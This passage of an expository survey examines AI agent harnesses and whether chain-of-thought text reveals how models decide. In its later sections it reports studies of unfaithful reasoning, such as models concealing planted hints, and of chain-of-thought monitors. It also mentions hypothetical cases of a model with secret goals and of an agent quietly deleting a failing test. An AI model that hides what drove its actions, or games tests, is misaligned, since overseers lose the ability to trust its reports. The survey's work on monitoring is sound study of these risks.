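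Tool requests changed in a similar way. An early harness explained in its prompt how to write a command, for instance on a line beginning with "Action:", and searched the output for such a line. If the model wrote "Let me run pytest" instead, nothing happened. Barbaste and colleagues credit a system called Toolformer with showing that models can learn to use external tools, and companies now train models to produce structured requests. For the first command in the date-bug run, the two styles look roughly like this:

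```
parsed text:     Action: shell[pytest -x]
trained call:    {"name": "shell", "arguments": {"command": "pytest -x"}}
```

Only the job of writing requests in a form that a parser accepts has moved into the model, and the harness still does the rest. The older style hasn't disappeared. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, describe the version of mini-SWE-agent they tested as having no tool-calling interface.

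They also measured the more recent move of planning from the harness into the model. They ran Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open coding model, in Claude Code on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks. Then they trained it further on 576 successful runs by another model, GLM-4.7, which had written a plan before each repair. They trained one version on only the planning turns and another on both planning and execution.

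| Version of the model | Source of the plan | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 42.8% |
| Original | The model itself, in a separate first step | 48.2% |
| Original | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% |
| Trained on planning turns | None | 53.8% |
| Trained on planning and execution | None | 52.8% |
| Trained on planning and execution | The model itself, in a separate first step | 55.8% |

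Training therefore gave the model most of what a stronger planner had supplied from outside. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that the model absorbed the planning habits of Claude Code. It may also have learned how to search code, since the planning turns show a capable model doing so with Claude Code's tools. A comparison with equally successful runs that had no planning step would have helped separate the two effects. The 15-point gain from Sonnet's plans is similarly hard to interpret, because the planning step allowed up to 500 turns of exploration that the model without a plan didn't get.

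The model and the harness are still separate, but because of these changes "harness", defined as everything except the model, covers different work in 2026 than it would have in 2022.

### Models trained inside one harness

Most of the gain from that training appeared only in Claude Code. Without a separate planning step, the model trained on planning and execution improved by 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. Before training, the model scored higher in OpenCode (46.0 percent) than in Claude Code (42.8 percent). Afterwards, it scored about five points higher in Claude Code. Thangarajah and colleagues call what the model learned a structural skill that transfers, and some of it evidently did transfer to the other two harnesses.

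Thangarajah and colleagues began with four coding agents that other groups had made by fine-tuning general models, which means training them further on a chosen set of examples. Much of the public data for this kind of fine-tuning came from runs in OpenHands. The study compared the scores of the four fine-tuned models and their two base models on SWE-bench Verified in four harnesses, with at most 100 turns per task. The last two columns below, calculated from the study's scores, give the gap between each model's best and worst harness.

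| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Gap in points | Gap as share of best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 | 21.0 | 72% |
| SWE-Lego, from Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 | 44.2 | 84% |
| SERA, from Qwen3-32B | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 | 27.8 | 51% |
| Nex-N1, from Qwen3-32B | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 | 35.2 | 69% |
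| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 | 13.6 | 49% |
| Nebius, from Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 | 29.3 | 59% |

Other papers cite this study for a loss of up to 29 points, which is how much the Nebius model's score fell when it was moved from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent. Its base model fell only 11 points between the same two harnesses. SWE-Lego and Nex-N1 fell even further. Nex-N1's developers had trained it on runs in several formats, so mixing formats did not reliably prevent the loss.

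The claim that base models vary far less is true in percentage points, but hardly true as a share of each model's best score. Qwen3-32B lost 72 percent of its best score in mini-SWE-agent, a larger share than three of the four fine-tuned models. A model that solves 29 percent of tasks can't fall by 40 points. Thangarajah and colleagues took the fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores from earlier publications but ran the other harnesses themselves, so differences in set-up may explain part of the falls.

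The fine-tuned models still beat their base models in 15 of the 16 comparisons in the table. The exception is SWE-Lego in OpenCode, which scored 8.4 percent. The model wrote its tool requests in a format that OpenCode's parser couldn't read, and most runs contained no usable action, so the score is poor evidence about the model's ability to program. A similar problem may explain part of a result in *CoTrace* (2026), where one fine-tuned model solved 24.7 percent of SWE-bench Lite in mini-SWE-agent and 35.0 percent in the harness its developers had built alongside it. Runs that ended without a proposed change fell from 155 in mini-SWE-agent to 64 in the developers' harness.

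It is less clear whether the same happens to the largest commercial models. Breunig (2026) argues in *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* that the big companies train their own harness designs into their models, which makes the models less general. But Liu and Han found little sign that models did better in their own company's harness on their 45 hard tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 in DeepSeek's own harness, compared with 19 to 23 in the other three. Companies may still train their models in their own harnesses, perhaps among many others, without making the models dependent on them.

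### Why the same weights can behave differently

Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, studied the dependence in a setting small enough for exact calculation. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on simple web-page tasks. At each step the model received a list of labelled fields, such as the task, the state of the page and the available actions. After training, they reversed the order of the fields and changed nothing else. Success fell from 85.0 to 19.2 percent, although the right action in every situation was the same. Showing the menu of actions as a list made almost no difference, while giving the actions new codes lowered success to between 57 and 68 percent.

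In the earlier notation, the harness turns the state s into a context c(s), and the model π returns text y. Let d be the parser that turns the text into an action a. The probability that the agent takes action a is:

```
Π(a | s)  =  Σ π(y | c(s)),    summed over every output y with d(y) = a
```

Here π is the model's policy over text, and Π is the agent's policy over actions. Both c and d belong to the harness, so the same weights can produce a different Π in a different harness.

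Mu and colleagues then split the agent's return J, which is its average reward minus a penalty for straying from the model's original behavior:

```
J  =  C − M
```

The ceiling C is the highest return that any policy could reach in the harness, and the mismatch M is how far this model's return, J, falls short of it. With the original field order, M was 0.015 and J was 0.423, so C was 0.438. Reversing the fields left C unchanged but raised M to 0.484, so the whole drop in J, to −0.046, came from mismatch.

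Further training can reduce M but can't change C. In a second experiment, a new harness allowed two clicks in one step. This raised the ceiling slightly and the mismatch much more, so the trained model did worse. After further training in the new harness, it did better than the original model and better than a copy that had trained equally long in the old one. The condition for such a reversal follows from the formula. With subscripts 1 and 2 for the old and new harness, and M₂′ for the mismatch after retraining:

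```
C₂ − M₂′  >  C₁ − M₁      means      M₂′  <  (C₂ − C₁) + M₁
```

Mu and colleagues retrained the model after each of nine harness changes that had at first lowered its performance. Seven of the new harnesses had a higher performance ceiling, and after retraining all seven did better than the original model and harness. The two with a lower ceiling gained nothing. A developer who had tried each new harness only with the existing model would have rejected all nine.

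These are toy tasks and a very small model. Nobody can calculate the ceiling for coding agents, so Mu and colleagues used a stronger model as a stand-in for the best possible policy. Their estimates ranked five harnesses in the same order as the harnesses' test scores, but the estimates came from only three tasks.

### Harnesses written in sentences

In a natural-language harness, some rules are sentences that a model interprets instead of code that a computer executes. The design by Pan and colleagues has four layers. The bottom layer is a basic agent loop whose only tool is a terminal. Another layer is a fixed text with instructions for carrying out harness documents, and these two layers form the runtime. The harness document is the part that changes from one harness to another. Ordinary scripts handle the steps that need precision.

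The document covers decisions such as how to divide the task, which roles to assign, where to save intermediate results, when to try again and what evidence to require before finishing. Tests, parsers, sandboxing and logging stay in code. For the date-bug agent, a document might include these lines:

```
Run all the tests after every edit.
If a test fails, try another repair, at most three times.
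Do not finish without a log that shows every test passing.
```

A conventional harness would enforce the last rule with a condition that blocks the final answer. In Pan and colleagues' system, a parent agent reads the rule, starts a child agent to make the repair, and is supposed to check for the log before accepting the result. The parent could misread or ignore the rule. By Macedo's standard, the written rule isn't a control mechanism, because it only works if a model follows it.

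Pan and colleagues tested three existing harnesses in three forms each, all with GPT-5.4 mini. OSWorld, the third benchmark, consists of tasks on a desktop computer.

| Benchmark | Original code | Document as an ordinary prompt | Document carried out by the runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.0% | 77.0% | 73.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 36.0% | 57.3% | 53.9% |
| OSWorld | 47.1% | 47.9% | 46.3% |

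The document for the first benchmark has 2,900 tokens, compared with 60,100 for the code it replaces, so people can read and edit it much more easily. That count excludes Codex, which ran both text versions. The scores don't show that prose works better than code, because the switch to text also replaced the underlying software. The special runtime did worse than the ordinary prompt on every benchmark. Pan and colleagues trace its main weakness to handoffs between parent and child, which preserved much less of the relevant information than a single shared context.

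They could also test a design decision by adding a paragraph of instructions. A paragraph on keeping state in files raised the OSWorld score from 44.4 to 58.3 percent, while one on compressing the context lowered it to 36.1 percent.

The runtime complicates the phrase "model plus harness" because its parent agent is a language model that is also part of the child's harness. Compaction already puts a model inside the harness in a small way. "The model" therefore has to mean the one doing the task, and people need to specify which one that is.

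### Harnesses that a model revises

The code harness in the Terminal-Bench row was itself the work of a model. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, search for better harnesses. The model that does the tasks, M, stays fixed, and the search looks for the harness H with the highest expected score:

```
H*  =  argmax over H of  E[ r(τ, x) ]
```

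Here x is a task, τ is the record of M attempting it in harness H, and r is the score. The search works like this:

```
run the starting harnesses; save their code, logs and scores
repeat N times:
    the coding agent reads whichever saved files it chooses
    it writes k new harnesses
    run each valid one on the search tasks
    save its code, logs and scores
test the best harnesses on tasks kept out of the search
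```

A typical run tries about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds. In one text-classification experiment, the best harness reached 41.3 percent when the coding agent had only the code and scores of earlier attempts, and 56.7 percent when it also had the full logs. A log can show that the date-bug agent failed just after the harness had deleted the error message the agent needed, which points to a specific repair that the score alone would not reveal.

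The best harness the search found averaged 48.6 percent accuracy on held-out classification tasks, compared with 40.9 percent for the best handmade one, and used less than a quarter as much context. Accuracy rose from 29 to 45 percent on Chinese criminal charges but fell from 16 to 14 percent on a chemistry task. A harness found for mathematics raised scores on 200 olympiad-level problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models that the search hadn't used.

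*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* proposes two nested loops. The inner loop revises a harness for one task, and the outer loop revises the inner loop's prompts, scoring rule and procedure across many tasks. The paper gives the algorithm but no results, and its authors plan to sell a product based on it. The paper also lists the choice of model as one component of the harness. This seems inconsistent with its formula "Agent = Model + Harness", because changing the model would also count as changing the harness.

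If a revised harness only compensated for the quirks of one model, it should be useless with another. Most tests have found otherwise:

- *MemoHarness* (2026) took a harness found with GPT-5.3-Codex to six other models, and all six improved on Terminal-Bench, by 9.8 points on average. If this test used the same 18 tasks as the paper's cost analysis, that is fewer than two tasks.
- In *HarnessCompass* (2026), a harness developed with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 70.0 to 73.8 percent.
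- *Harness^2* (2026) moved a harness from Gemini 3.5 Flash to three other models. On coding tasks GLM-5 gained 17.3 points, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 2.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash gained 0.3.

The same harness can therefore help one model a great deal and another hardly at all. Meta-Harness had mixed results in two papers that promote rival methods and so are not neutral. *AutoSaddler* (2026) optimized several harnesses with Opus 4.6 and reran them with the smaller Haiku 4.5. With Haiku, AutoSaddler's own harness scored 35.6 percent, Meta-Harness's scored 30.2 percent and the unrevised one scored 30.0 percent. In *TransHarness* (2026), a harness revised by Meta-Harness scored 69.0 when moved to a new benchmark, below the original harness's 73.2.

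*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) goes further and trains one model both to solve tasks and to edit its own harness. On the classification task, this 8-billion-parameter model performed about as well as Meta-Harness. The weights and the harness develop together, but they are still separate files.

### Two parts or one pair?

People who consider the parts separable can point to an explicit interface. The harness sends text, the model returns text, and a developer can replace either one. Thangarajah and colleagues replaced the model without altering Claude Code, using a program that intercepts its requests and sends them to another company's model. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenHands can do the reverse and use Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI as an interchangeable backend. Replacement doesn't always work. When Thangarajah and colleagues tried Codex, every request returned a success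 code, but the program froze after 10 to 18 exchanges and produced no repairs.

One objection is that the model and harness are separable only in theory, because behavior depends on how they are paired. Reversing a few fields ruined a trained model, and *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models on a benchmark. The formula J = C − M also has no term for the model alone. M is a property of the pair, and C isn't quite a property of the harness alone, because the penalty in J compares the agent with the original model. In Mu and colleagues' tests, a harness that only added instructions could raise the ceiling by changing how that original model behaved.

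Both positions are right about different things. A model and a harness can be replaceable parts even though their effects on behavior aren't additive. Similarly, you can change a rectangle's width without changing its height, but it makes no sense to ask how much of the area comes from the width. How much a model and a harness depend on each other varies from pair to pair and has to be measured. The dependence was severe for SWE-Lego in OpenCode and barely visible for Claude Opus 5.5.

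Names such as "scaffolded LLM" suggest a model that stays the same while someone builds around it. Such names would be fine, as would crediting a result to the model, if all that mattered was that the model and the software could be replaced separately. But they would mislead if only the combination mattered. People would then need a name for each combination, and "the model" would identify little more than a file.

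The evidence supports keeping "model" and "harness" as names for parts, while attributing behavior to a specific model and harness together, with the version of each. Because training leaves traces of a harness in the weights, a useful description also names the harness in which the model was trained. For example, Nebius's model solved 20.4 percent of the tasks in mini-SWE-agent, but 49.7 percent in OpenHands, where it was trained. The first score alone suggests a weak model, and naming the training harness gives readers a reason to check the second.

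## Does the system's written reasoning show how it decides?

Early descriptions of AutoGPT and similar programs presented an agent as a stream of verbal reasoning that directs software, much like a person who thinks aloud before acting. Several writers drew a conclusion about safety from this picture. Their argument has four steps:

1. The harness keeps the agent's goals, plans and memories as text.
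2. People can read and edit that text.
3. The text largely determines what the agent does.
4. People can therefore understand and correct such an agent more easily than a system trained end to end, meaning a single network that learns to turn observations directly into actions.

The first two steps hold for most of the harnesses described so far. The third is a claim about how models behave, and the conclusion depends on it. In the date-bug run, the model wrote that the invoice should fall due on the last day of the shorter month, then made the matching edit. If it had already settled on the edit before writing this, the sentence would describe the edit correctly but might not give the reason for it.

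### Two versions of the safety argument

When Herd proposed the name "language model cognitive architecture" in 2023, he also argued for what he called natural language alignment. A user writes the agent's main goal in English, and the harness can repeat it in the context as often as necessary. In his view, the model can weigh practical goals against ethical ones much as a well-informed person does, and it should keep playing the character the text describes because it has no goals of its own. Since the system also does much of its thinking in English, developers could have it compare each plan with its written goals and call in a human if they conflicted. Herd expected companies to build such agents anyway because they would be useful, so he thought the safety benefits would take little extra effort.

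He warned that nobody knew how much processing a model did to produce each string of text, and that its output might come to differ from that processing. He also warned that the transcripts would be too long for people to read without help. After the first reasoning models appeared, Herd suggested having a fresh copy of the model review plans and actions. He thought this might partly work even if the written reasoning was unreliable, but he also worried that intensive training could move nearly all the useful reasoning out of the text.

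*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) relies more on the design of the harness. It defines a "language agent" as a language model plus one or more files of sentences that serve as the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations. The harness determines how the model uses each kind of sentence, and a sentence counts as a desire because the harness treats it as one. The argument doesn't require the agent to have real mental states.

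They claim that this design reduces three problems. The first is choosing a reward that captures what people want. In one experiment, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to flip the brick over. A language agent could instead read the instruction "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos." The second problem is learning the wrong goal. A system trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake, whereas a language agent could read that the keys are only for opening chests. The third is that people can't tell why a neural network acts as it does, whereas they can read a language agent's goals and plans.

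To illustrate how much this might matter, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from Carlsmith's estimate of the chance of a catastrophic loss of human control over artificial general intelligence if someone builds it. The estimate multiplies four probabilities: that safe systems are much harder to build than power-seeking ones, that some systems receive inputs that make them seek power, that this permanently disempowers humanity, and that this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

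```
Carlsmith             0.4  × 0.65  × 0.4  × 0.95  ≈  10%
modest reductions     0.2  × 0.49  × 0.2  × 0.95  ≈  1.9%
large reductions      0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95  ≈  0.05%
```

The second and third lines give the results if language agents halve the first and third factors or divide them by ten, with a smaller cut to the second. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini chose those reductions to match their own judgment, so the results reflect their confidence and aren't further evidence for it. In a later reply to a critic named Yum, Kirk-Giannini stressed that the claim covers loss of control, not deliberate misuse.

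Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also think a model that secretly has goals of its own could do little harm, because nobody tells it that its outputs drive an agent. That premise doesn't fit current agents. The date-bug model's context lists its tools, and developers now train models inside particular harnesses. This training also brings back the problem of choosing a reward, since a model's response to a written goal depends partly on what its training rewarded. Their better reason is that using the agent doesn't change the model's weights, so a plan that lasts beyond one call has to pass through the agent's memory, where people can look for it.

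### What a model might gain by talking to itself

Both versions assume that the sentences inside these systems affect what the systems do. Buckner draws a reason to expect this from the psychology of inner speech. He argues that a bare language model lacks memories that carry over between sessions, a stable view of its surroundings, lasting goals, an imagination for trying things out, emotional reactions and the ability to stick to a long plan. A chatbot may answer an insult angrily, but the anger disappears once the insult is deleted from the context.

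Children also talk to themselves. The psychologist Jean Piaget considered this an immature form of conversation that children outgrow, while Lev Vygotsky thought it helped them solve problems and later became silent inner speech. A child who recites a rhyme about rabbit ears while tying a shoe uses the words to remember the order of the steps and keep attention on the right loop. Buckner lists six such uses of language, taken from the philosopher Andy Clark. They include supporting memory, coordinating plans, and turning ideas into objects that a thinker can rearrange.

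Some artificial systems show similar benefits. Inner Monologue, a Google robot, has separate components that describe the scene and report whether each action succeeded. Their written reports all go into the language model's prompt. When researchers made a block too heavy to lift and hinted at why the robot had failed, the model proposed finding a lighter one. Tree of Thoughts, the puzzle solver, solved 74 percent of a set of arithmetic puzzles by writing out and evaluating partial solutions, compared with 7.3 percent for GPT-4 alone.

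But text can help a model without expressing its reasoning. Buckner describes an experiment in which Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained models to produce meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, before answering. With the filler, the models reached 94 to 100 percent accuracy on two sets of artificial problems that they couldn't solve without it. The extra tokens apparently let the network do more computation. Buckner also points out that some people report almost no inner speech and still reason. He concludes that inner speech is one strategy among several.

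### Planted hints and missing reasons

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately describes what influenced the model's output. Researchers usually test this by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." If the model switches to B, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

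In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged it between 39.7 percent of the time (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9 percent of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Chen and colleagues had earlier reported 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

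A keyword search also found acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. Young suggests that models recognize the influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are shorter and leave out most things. Either way, someone who sees only a readable summary, such as the one Codex keeps beside the encrypted reasoning, can't run the same check.

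Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini anticipated this kind of evidence and replied that nobody would give a language agent biased prompts, and that GPT-4 hadn't made the same errors when they tried it. In the first reply, they underestimate how much an agent reads. If `dates.py` had contained an old comment saying "I think invoices should fall due after 30 days," the harness would have put that opinion into the context with the rest of the file. Young's results show that the second reply has not held up for later models. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts without planted hints, though at relatively low rates.

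Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse an unfaithful account with an incomplete one. A network does many computations in parallel, so any short account in sentences must omit some of them. They sampled many responses to each question from three small models and calculated the chance that at least one of k responses mentions the hint. If n responses follow the hint and c of those mention it, the chance is:

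```
faithful@k  =  1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For one model and one kind of hint, the result rose to nearly 0.9 at k = 16, which they take as a sign that the accounts were incomplete. It barely rose for two other kinds of hint.

This measure can be high even when few responses mention the hint. If 2 of 20 do, faithful@1 is 0.10 but faithful@16 is 0.97. Someone supervising an agent has only the one chain of thought that preceded the action, not sixteen. Another of Zaman and Srivastava's results supports their case better. Some of a hint's effect on the answer passed through chains of thought that never mentioned the hint, so those chains of thought did influence the answer.

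*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares probes, small classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its internal activity, with another language model that predicts the answer by reading the chain of thought as it grows. On fairly easy questions that mostly require recall, the probes could predict DeepSeek-R1's answer long before the text revealed it. On hard science questions, the probes' and the reader's predictions improved together. The average difference between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model, at 0.435 and 0.227. The models therefore seem to have written much of their reasoning on easy questions after they had effectively settled on an answer.

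Citing the evidence of unfaithfulness, the 2025 paper *CoT Is Not Explainability* warns broadly against treating a chain of thought as an explanation of a decision. It found that 16 of 42 medical AI papers do this. The warning is justified for a patient or a judge who needs to know why a system reached a decision, but someone who only needs to notice trouble doesn't need a full explanation.

### When the model needs the text

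METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) asks whether people can detect what a model is doing from a chain of thought that isn't strictly faithful. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, gave three models mathematics problems they couldn't solve on their own, along with clues to the answers, so a correct answer meant the model had used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from trivial ones to emails containing brainteasers that the model had to solve first.

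The difficulty of the clue mattered a lot. METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model couldn't work out the clue without a chain of thought. In only three did the model plausibly neither mention the clue nor show the steps of working it out. This standard is looser than Young's. In one of METR's invented examples, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2" and the model claims that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7. The model is wrong about the source, but a reader can follow the calculation. By the stricter standard, which requires the model to admit using the clue, the models were unreliable even on difficult clues.

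METR then gave another model the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. This detector caught 99.3 percent of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2 percent of those that didn't. It did almost as well on clues that were easy enough to use without written reasoning. A 3.8 percent rate of false alarms still matters when the behavior is rare. If one run in 1,000 used a clue, the detector would raise about 99 correct alarms and 3,800 false ones in 100,000 runs. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, so ordinary use may give different results.

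Other work supports the main pattern. Dhoot tested 11 models from six families and found that they often followed simple hints unfaithfully, but rarely hints that required computation. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) scored reasoning on whether a person could follow it and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored high on both. The researchers caution that these scores measure default behavior, and that models that try to evade monitoring still need to be tested.

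A model's design also affects how much its text reveals, because some models do more computation between visible words. DiffusionGemma refines whole blocks of text instead of writing one token at a time, yet *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found it about as easy to monitor as an ordinary Gemma model, possibly because it still writes the blocks in order, so its reasoning from one block to the next remains visible. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations had this kind of design change in mind when they called monitorability "new and fragile" in the subtitle of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025).

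The step from text to action in the safety argument is therefore most secure for reasoning that a model can't do without writing. This is more reassuring for long, complicated plans than for simple actions with serious effects. Deleting a failing test, for example, takes one short command and little thought. A model might do that without writing down its reason, although the harness would still record the command.

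### The chain of thought and the harness's record

"The agent's text" covers two kinds of material. One is the chain of thought, in which the model describes or carries out its reasoning. The other is the record that the harness keeps, with its commands, tool results and stored notes. These are evidence of different things:

| Text | Where it comes from | What it is good evidence of | How it can mislead |
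|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The model | Reasoning that the model can't do without writing | It can omit what influenced an action |
| Command | The model writes it and the harness runs it | What the agent tried to do | It doesn't give the reason |
| Tool result | The software that ran | What happened, as far as the tool reports it | It can be incomplete |
| Stored note | Usually the model | What later calls can draw on | It can be false, and the model can ignore it |

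Doubts about faithfulness hardly affect the log of commands and tool results. If the harness logged that `pytest` ran and a December test failed, that entry doesn't depend on what the model says about its reasoning. The log can still be incomplete, for example if a command starts a script whose later effects the harness doesn't record.

But actions alone can reveal much less about a model's reasons. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two small models that pass their internal state through the same layers several times before producing each token. Monitors given only the models' actions did much worse than monitors given the chain of thought. The results also varied greatly. On the Law Judgment task, the actions-only score for the smaller model fell from 93 to 32 percent as the number of loops rose from four to eight, while the score for the larger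 model stayed above 95 percent. These are experimental models with at most 2.6 billion parameters, so the gap may be larger or smaller for a commercial coding agent.

The model writes its own stored notes, so they can contain the same omissions and errors as a chain of thought. A note saying "all tests pass" does not show that they passed. Summaries written during compaction have the same weakness, but people can check them against the full log if the harness keeps it, as OpenHands does.

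On the other hand, a note is one of the few ways for an earlier session to influence a later one. Suppose the date-bug agent saved "check December when changing months." If it tested a December invoice the following week, the note might be the cause, or the model might have done so anyway because of its training. A developer can find out by running the task many times with the note and many times without it. Being able to make this comparison is a practical advantage of storing memories as text, and it works even if the model describes its own reasoning incorrectly. None of the experiments above tested stored notes, so it remains unclear how closely agents follow them.

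### Does "verbal reasoning" belong in the definition?

Verbal reasoning is common in language model agents, but it shouldn't be part of the definition because the agent loop works without it. If the date-bug model had requested `pytest` without first writing "I should see the failure before changing anything", the harness would have run the same command. Liu and Han's agents also kept solving tasks with the model's reasoning switched off.

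A definition that required verbal reasoning would also make a system's classification depend on a disputed fact about how it works internally. DeepSeek-R1 might qualify when answering a hard science question but not an easy one, even with the same weights and harness. A definition can safely require that the model and the harness communicate through text.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's "language agent" is still a useful name for a narrower design, in which the program gives stored sentences fixed roles as beliefs, desires and plans. The date-bug agent isn't a clear example, because it has a goal in the user's message and a record of what happened but no separate files of beliefs or desires. "Stores its goals and plans as sentences" would describe the narrower design more accurately than "reasons in language," because a reader can check the first description in the harness's code.

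## How much of the performance comes from the model and how much from the software?

A benchmark score depends on both the model and the harness, but researchers can measure how much it changes when they replace either one. Three studies from 2026 did this with coding agents, and their results seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that the choice of harness mattered several times more than the choice of model. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues found that the model mattered about nine times more than the harness. Liu and Han found that replacing the harness usually changed the score no more than running the same agent again.

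### A harness effect 7.8 times the model effect

Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, differences between harnesses often change scores at least as much as differences between models of similar strength. They call this the Binding Constraint Thesis. To test it, they ran three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice in each of three harnesses they built for the experiment.

The minimal harness keeps the whole history, passes on raw error messages and never retries a failed tool call. The improved harness summarizes old steps, offers fewer tools, explains errors in a fixed format and retries failed calls. The full harness also checks the agent's work at every step, looks for repeated actions and can return the run to an earlier checkpoint. Each agent could take at most 50 steps. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the two runs, and the variance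 of each row and column.

| Harness | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 56.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 1.17 |
| Full | 65.5 | 63.5 | 60.5 | 4.22 |
| **Variance across harnesses** | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. GLM-5.1 averages 58.2, and its three scores lie 5.7 below, 1.7 below and 7.3 above that:

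```
GLM-5.1:                       (5.7² + 1.7² + 7.3²) / 3       =  29.56
average across harnesses:      (29.56 + 12.17 + 13.72) / 3    =  18.48
average across models:         (1.72 + 1.17 + 4.22) / 3       =   2.37
ratio:                         18.48 / 2.37                   =   7.8
```

In the logs from the minimal harness, agents often found a plausible repair but then ran out of steps, lost track of something they had learned earlier or broke other tests. The full harness caught many failed edits and useless test commands before the agent submitted its work, which seems to have contributed to the gains.

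The best model also changed with the harness. GPT-5.4 led in the minimal one, Kimi K2.6 in the improved one and GLM-5.1 in the full one. Comparing each pair of the three models across each pair of the three harnesses gives nine comparisons, and the models' order reversed in six of them. Two of those reversals depend on Kimi's half-point lead over GPT-5.4 in the improved harness, a difference of one task in one of the two runs.

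### Much smaller effects in existing harnesses

Dan and colleagues tested harnesses that people already use. Their benchmark is a cleaned-up version of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long programming tasks. They repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks, for instance because hidden tests checked for behavior missing from the instructions. They ran three open-weight models on the remaining 642 tasks, with one counted attempt per task in each harness.

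| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

Inkling clearly did worse in Pi than in the other two harnesses, by 5.8 and 7.5 points. For the other two models, only one of six comparisons between harnesses was statistically significant. Kimi K3 scored 1.7 points higher in OpenCode than in Pi, with a p-value of 0.03, which is weak evidence when there are six comparisons.

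Dan and colleagues also scored every attempt as either solved or failed and split the variance in outcomes by source. Differences between tasks accounted for 31.7 percent, the model for 2.65 percent, the harness for 0.29 percent and particular pairings of model and harness for 0.36 percent. They describe the remaining 65 percent as variation between runs, but with only one attempt per combination, it must also include the effect of certain models being good at certain tasks.

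Liu and Han measured the variation between identical runs. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun typically changed 13 percent of outcomes from solved to failed or the reverse. Replacing the harness also changed 13 percent, while replacing the model changed 26 percent.

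The agents' behavior followed the same pattern. Liu and Han compared which source files two attempts at a task had edited, on a scale where 1 means exactly the same files. Reruns scored 0.80, attempts in different harnesses 0.79 and attempts by different models 0.74. A given model mostly edited the same files, even though the tools differed between harnesses.

They also looked for tasks that one harness reliably wins. In 12 cases, two harnesses got different results on a task in both runs, and the same harness won both times in only 5 of them. When two models got different results in both runs, the same model won both times in 10 of 15 cases. Both samples are too small to rule out chance, but they are consistent with the other results.

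No harness led consistently across the seven models. On the 447 easier tasks, which four of the models attempted, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points, with a 90 percent interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

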